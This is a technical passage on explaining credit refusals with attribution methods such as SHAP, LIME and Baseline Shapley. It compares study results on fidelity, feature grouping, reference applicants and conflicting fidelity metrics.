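The researchers trained four models on credit-bureau records of credit card applicants. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a large neural network and an XGBoost tree ensemble used all 652. The researchers counted an applicant as refused if the predicted probability of default was above 10%. They used each tool to identify four reasons for each of the same 3,000 refusals.

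Nobody knew the correct reasons, so Blattner and colleagues tested fidelity in two indirect ways. In the neighbour test, they found another applicant with nearly the same values for the four named features and checked whether the model would accept that person. If late payments and high card use explain Ana's refusal, the model should also refuse most people who share them. In the perturbation test, they improved the four features and measured the change in the predicted probability of default. They also ran both tests with randomly chosen features.

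The table gives averages. "SHAP" covers only the four tools that ranked features by signed value, and "complex" means the XGBoost model and the large network.

| Model | Source of the four reasons | Neighbours accepted (lower is better) | Change in default probability, in points (lower is better) | Refusals that became acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
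| Complex | Random features | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic | SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic | LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic | Random features | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, LIME's reasons were hardly better than random ones. Part of the gap probably comes from how the tools turned attributions into reasons. Suppose late payments raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 1.2, card use raises them by 0.5, and a long credit history lowers them by 0.9. A tool that ranks attributions by size and ignores their sign will give the long credit history as the second reason for refusal. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features this way, as did two SHAP tools not shown in the table. On the complex models, about 19% of the neighbours for these SHAP tools were accepted, compared with 4% for the signed versions. A lender could lose most of the benefit of a good attribution method by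 ignoring the sign.

The two tests give different results for the logistic regression. SHAP did better when the researchers held the four features fixed and looked at other applicants, but LIME did better when they changed the four features. This difference could be due to chance, since there were few tools and they varied widely. But the two tests also measure different things, so a larger sample would not necessarily make their results agree.

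Even with the best tool, improving the features it gave as reasons turned only 15% of the complex models' refusals into acceptances. These models spread their weight over hundreds of features, and many applicants were far from the 10% limit.

The study's reasons differ from those in real notices, where lenders usually convert features into standard phrases such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The researchers could not test this conversion because the data provider had required them to hide some feature names.

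### One fact recorded in two columns

The Rashomon effect, in which models with similar predictions rely on different features, can also change the reasons on a notice. Suppose a bank has two records of late payments, its own and a credit bureau's, which match for every past applicant. Three models use these records differently but make identical predictions. Ana has a late payment and a short credit history, and all three give her a 60% probability of default. An approved applicant with neither problem gets 10%. The table divides the difference of 0.50 among the features.

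| Model | Late payment, bank's record | Late payment, bureau's record | Short credit history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: uses the bank's record | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | Late payment (bank) |
| B: uses the bureau's record | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Late payment (bureau) |
| C: averages the two records | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Short credit history |

All three explanations are correct, but no two models share a main reason, so consistency measured by the top feature is 0%. If the bank adds the two late-payment columns together, late payments become the main reason for all three models, and consistency rises to 100%.

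The neighbour test would not detect an explanation of model A that wrongly named the bureau's record, because everyone with a late payment in one record also has it in the other. The perturbation test would detect the mistake, since changing the bureau's record alone does not affect model A's output. Blattner and colleagues used this idea as a further check. On the complex models, changing the features named by the signed SHAP tools always moved the prediction more than changing the features most closely correlated with them. For LIME, this was true in 56% of comparisons.

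Real models share more reasons than A, B and C do, but not many. When the signed SHAP tools each picked four features for the XGBoost model and the large network, an average of 30% matched, or about 1.2 of the four. Picking at random from the 652 features would give less than 1%. The two models ranked applicants by risk about equally well, scoring 0.87 and 0.86 out of 1, but they may still have given the same person different predictions.

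The logistic regression and the small network used the same 44 features and scored 0.82 and 0.80, but the overlap was only 7%, below the 9% expected from random choice. Either the models worked very differently or some tools handled the small network badly, and the overlap alone is not enough to tell which.

Grouping related features removes some of the differences between models' explanations. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and sorted the features into six groups, such as late payments and card borrowing. Because they had generated the data, they could compare a trained tree ensemble with the true formula for default. The two were almost equally good at ranking applicants, and their explanations had the same leading group for 93% of refusals. This agreement is much higher than the overlap between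 the FinRegLab models, but the test was easier because there were six possible answers instead of 652 and the ensemble had learned from data that the formula produced.

Blattner and colleagues also compared tools after grouping features. On the complex models, two signed SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four reasons. Sorting features into 14 kinds of information, such as loan balance or credit limit, raised this to 2.3, and sorting them by type of loan raised it to 3.1. The researchers conclude that broader feature families and correlations account for most of the disagreement between good tools. However, only the sorting by loan type removed most of the disagreement, and it has just four categories, so many matches would happen by chance.

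Grouping also makes it harder for applicants to find errors in their records. Suppose the bureau wrongly records a late payment for someone whose bank record is clean. The error does not affect model A's prediction, but it raises model B's predicted probability of default by 0.30. A notice that gives "late payments" as the reason is accurate for model B, but it does not show the applicant which record to check.

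Sudjianto and Burakov measure how much a part of the credit record reveals about default once a lender knows everything else. For example, if learning an applicant's card borrowing raises the estimated risk of default from 10% to 20%, it adds ln 2.25, or 0.81, to the log-odds. Each of the two late-payment columns adds nothing by this measure, because the other already contains the same fact. They warn that the measure does not supply reasons for refusal, because it describes the evidence about default, not how the model scored the applicant.

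### Baseline Shapley

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, designed a procedure specifically for these notices. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The procedure, called Baseline Shapley, compares the refused applicant with an approved one:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
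2. Divide the difference between the two applicants' log-odds of default among the features, using Shapley values with the reference applicant's values as the baseline.
3. Give the features with the largest values as the reasons.

Ten features require 1,024 runs of the model. The procedure uses no random samples and always gives the same answer for the same reference.

The calculation switches features from one applicant's values to the other's, which can create impossible applicants, such as someone with no overdue accounts and a large overdue amount. Nair and colleagues therefore suggest switching closely related features together. They also argue that lenders should constrain their models so that, for example, more overdue accounts never lower the predicted risk, because otherwise an accurate notice could contain an absurd reason. In their simulated data, a constrained neural network ranked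 new customers slightly better than an unconstrained one (0.797 against 0.787).

### Rank and cut-off

A credit notice shows only crudely how important each factor was, because a factor is either on the list or not. Doubling every attribution would leave the notice unchanged, but a tiny error could change it if two factors on either side of the cut-off had nearly equal attributions.

One of Nair and colleagues' worked examples shows how much the cut-off matters. The model gave the applicant an 86% probability of default, and the lender refused anyone above 25%. The table shows the contributions to the log-odds before and after grouping.

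| Feature | Separate contribution | Group | Group's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days overdue | 1.85 | Late payments | 4.48 |
| Total amount overdue | 1.71 | Late payments | |
| Accounts 60 days overdue | 0.98 | Late payments | |
| Short credit history | 1.57 | Credit history | 1.79 |
| Average card balance | 0.03 | Balances | −0.33 |
| Total balance | −0.20 | Balances | |
| Two measures of credit use | −0.03 | Credit use | −0.02 |

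If the lender kept the features separate, a notice with two reasons would mention overdue accounts twice and leave out the short credit history. If the lender grouped them, the two reasons would cover both problems, and no other group counts against the applicant. The grouped list is also more stable. In the ungrouped list, the second and third features are only 0.14 apart, so a small change in the model could alter a two-reason notice. The second and third groups are 1.8 apart.

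A lender could calculate this gap for every refusal. A small gap at the cut-off would mean that the last reason on the notice is hardly more important than the first one left out.

Blattner and colleagues tested the order of the reasons directly, by checking whether improving the first two reasons changed the prediction more than improving the other two. On the complex models, every SHAP tool passed this test, and LIME passed it in 89% of comparisons. On models that the companies had built themselves, the first two reasons mattered more only 50% to 78% of the time, compared with about 50% for a random order.

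### The choice of reference applicant

Nair and colleagues leave the choice of reference applicant to the lender and discuss several options. The lender could use the same strong profile for everyone, such as the median or a high percentile of each feature. It could instead use the applicant's own profile with the smallest change that would have led to approval, or the smallest such change in features that the applicant can influence. They consider the smallest change most favourable to the applicant, but the approval boundary is an estimate, and a different reference for each person is harder to justify to customers.

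Their own examples use a very demanding reference, the 75th percentile of each feature, which gives a default probability of only 1.6%. One refused applicant had a probability of 29%, which is 3.24 log-odds units above the reference but only 0.22 above the 25% limit. The contributions therefore explain a gap almost 15 times as large as the one that led to the refusal.

Even among references near the limit, the choice can change the reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant in their simulation with 50 people who had only just passed. They selected the 50 first at random, then by taking those the model's trees had sorted most like the applicant. Changing how the 50 were selected changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true formula changed it for only 7%, so in this simulation the choice of reference mattered much more than the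 model's errors.

One applicant had a serious late payment and was using 53% of the available card limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of its members had ever paid late. When the applicant was compared with this group, late payments contributed 1.87 and card borrowing −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had paid late, but the group used only 27% of its limits. In that comparison, late payments contributed 0.61 and card borrowing 1.14. The researchers picked this case because the change was unusually large. The applicant and the model were the same in both comparisons, and both groups seem to fit the regulation's first example method.

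### Three fidelity metrics with three winners

A lender may not be able to settle such questions by measuring which explanation has the highest fidelity, because the answer can depend entirely on the metric. Shanklin and colleagues show this with a small example. In terms of credit, an application has four problems that together produce a refusal score of 20. Correcting the problems one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations, each naming its two highest-ranked problems as the reasons.

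| Attributions | Problems named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one metric. The attributions in the top row exactly match the effects of correcting single problems, so their infidelity is 0. But problems 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so they poorly explain what was enough for refusal. Correcting problems 3 and 4 therefore removes almost the whole score, which gives the bottom row the best comprehensiveness.

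The metrics rank different explanations highest because they test different altered applications and give high scores to different responses. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of such conflicts: people may disagree about what fidelity means, agree on the meaning but test different claims, or test the same claim with imperfect measurements. They attribute the conflict between these metrics to the second source. All the metrics they examine use the model's outputs to evaluate an explanation, but a list of features is not a definite claim until someone decides how to read it. The reason "no signature" for the bank's form with two faults was ambiguous in the same way.

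### Whether better measurement would remove the conflict

One objection is that fidelity metrics are still crude, and that many conflicts between them come from too few samples, off-distribution inputs or faulty software. Better measurement should reduce those conflicts.

The three metrics in the table would each pick a different winner even with unlimited computing power. The score is known for every combination of problems that the metrics use, so there is no sampling error, and all three metrics treat a corrected problem in the same way. The score never falls when a problem is added, so the example does not depend on a strange model.

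To check whether two metrics really conflict, a lender can increase the number of samples, fix the replacement values and repeat the comparison. If the metrics still disagree, they are probably testing different claims. The FinRegLab result for logistic regression could be such a case, because the neighbour test resembles sufficiency and the perturbation test resembles comprehensiveness.

The argument is weaker as a general account of fidelity. Shanklin and colleagues leave out tests that retrain the model, such as ROAR. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must match the model's internal calculation would not accept outputs as the common standard, and that disagreement would be about what "faithful" means. Shanklin and colleagues also concede that the choice of replacement value can be part of the claim or a measurement problem, depending on the setting.

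If model A uses only the bank's record, a credit notice based on the bureau's duplicate record does not describe a factor "actually scored". A test that uses only realistic inputs can't detect this error, because the two records match for every real applicant.

### What the purpose of a notice settles

Shanklin and colleagues argue that if better measurement cannot settle which metric to use, the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. To make that choice, they consider what the notice explains, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. Congress wanted notices to discourage discrimination, help people correct errors and help them understand where they fell short.

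They find that all three kinds of grounds favour a reference applicant close to the pass mark. The notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, the regulation's first example uses applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and such a comparison shows people what they were missing. This is a good case against the 75th-percentile profile. The regulation supports it less clearly, because its other example uses the average of all applicants. The argument also leaves open which applicants near the pass mark to use, and that choice changed a third of the leading reasons in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation.

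How to treat problems that act together is still an open question. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5.

| Problem | Baseline Shapley | Fall in log-odds if only this is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
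| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two Baseline Shapley reasons lists late payments and recent applications. If the applicant is 3.5 above the limit, correcting the card-use figure would lead to approval, but correcting either of the listed items alone would not. If the card-use figure is a mistake in the credit record, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

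Ranking problems by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case, but it fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger the same penalty. Correcting one then leaves the penalty in place, so both score 0, as every feature of the bank's form with two faults did under EXPLAIN. Shanklin and colleagues therefore propose no replacement rule, but ask lenders who use Baseline Shapley to justify why the way it divides joint effects should decide what applicants are told.

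A longer notice would sometimes avoid the difficulty. A notice with four reasons would include all four problems in the table, so their order would hardly matter. This helps a lender with six groups of features more than one with 652 separate features.

Testing the procedure with a fidelity metric may not help the lender justify it. Shanklin and colleagues prove that choosing the largest Baseline Shapley values is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a weighted version of faithfulness correlation. Baseline Shapley notices therefore get the top score on that metric by definition, whether or not they help applicants.

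The FinRegLab results show how far the purposes of a notice can diverge in practice. Blattner and colleagues asked companies for the reasons for each refusal and for changes that could get the applicant approved within a year. The table gives averages across the tools.

| Model | Changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
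| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

One tool got 98% of the XGBoost refusals approved, but it proposed an average of 235 changes per person, too many for anyone to use. For the two complex models, the typical applicant's reasons for refusal and proposed changes had only one feature in common, and more than a third of applicants had none. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, since an old default may be a principal reason for refusal even though the applicant cannot undo it. The comparison also counted only exact matches, so it treated closely related features as different.

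Knowing what drives a model was also not enough to improve it. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same project, examined features that tools had identified as the main sources of disparities between groups of applicants. Dropping those features did not make the models less discriminatory and often made their predictions much worse. Automated searches for alternative models did improve fairness.
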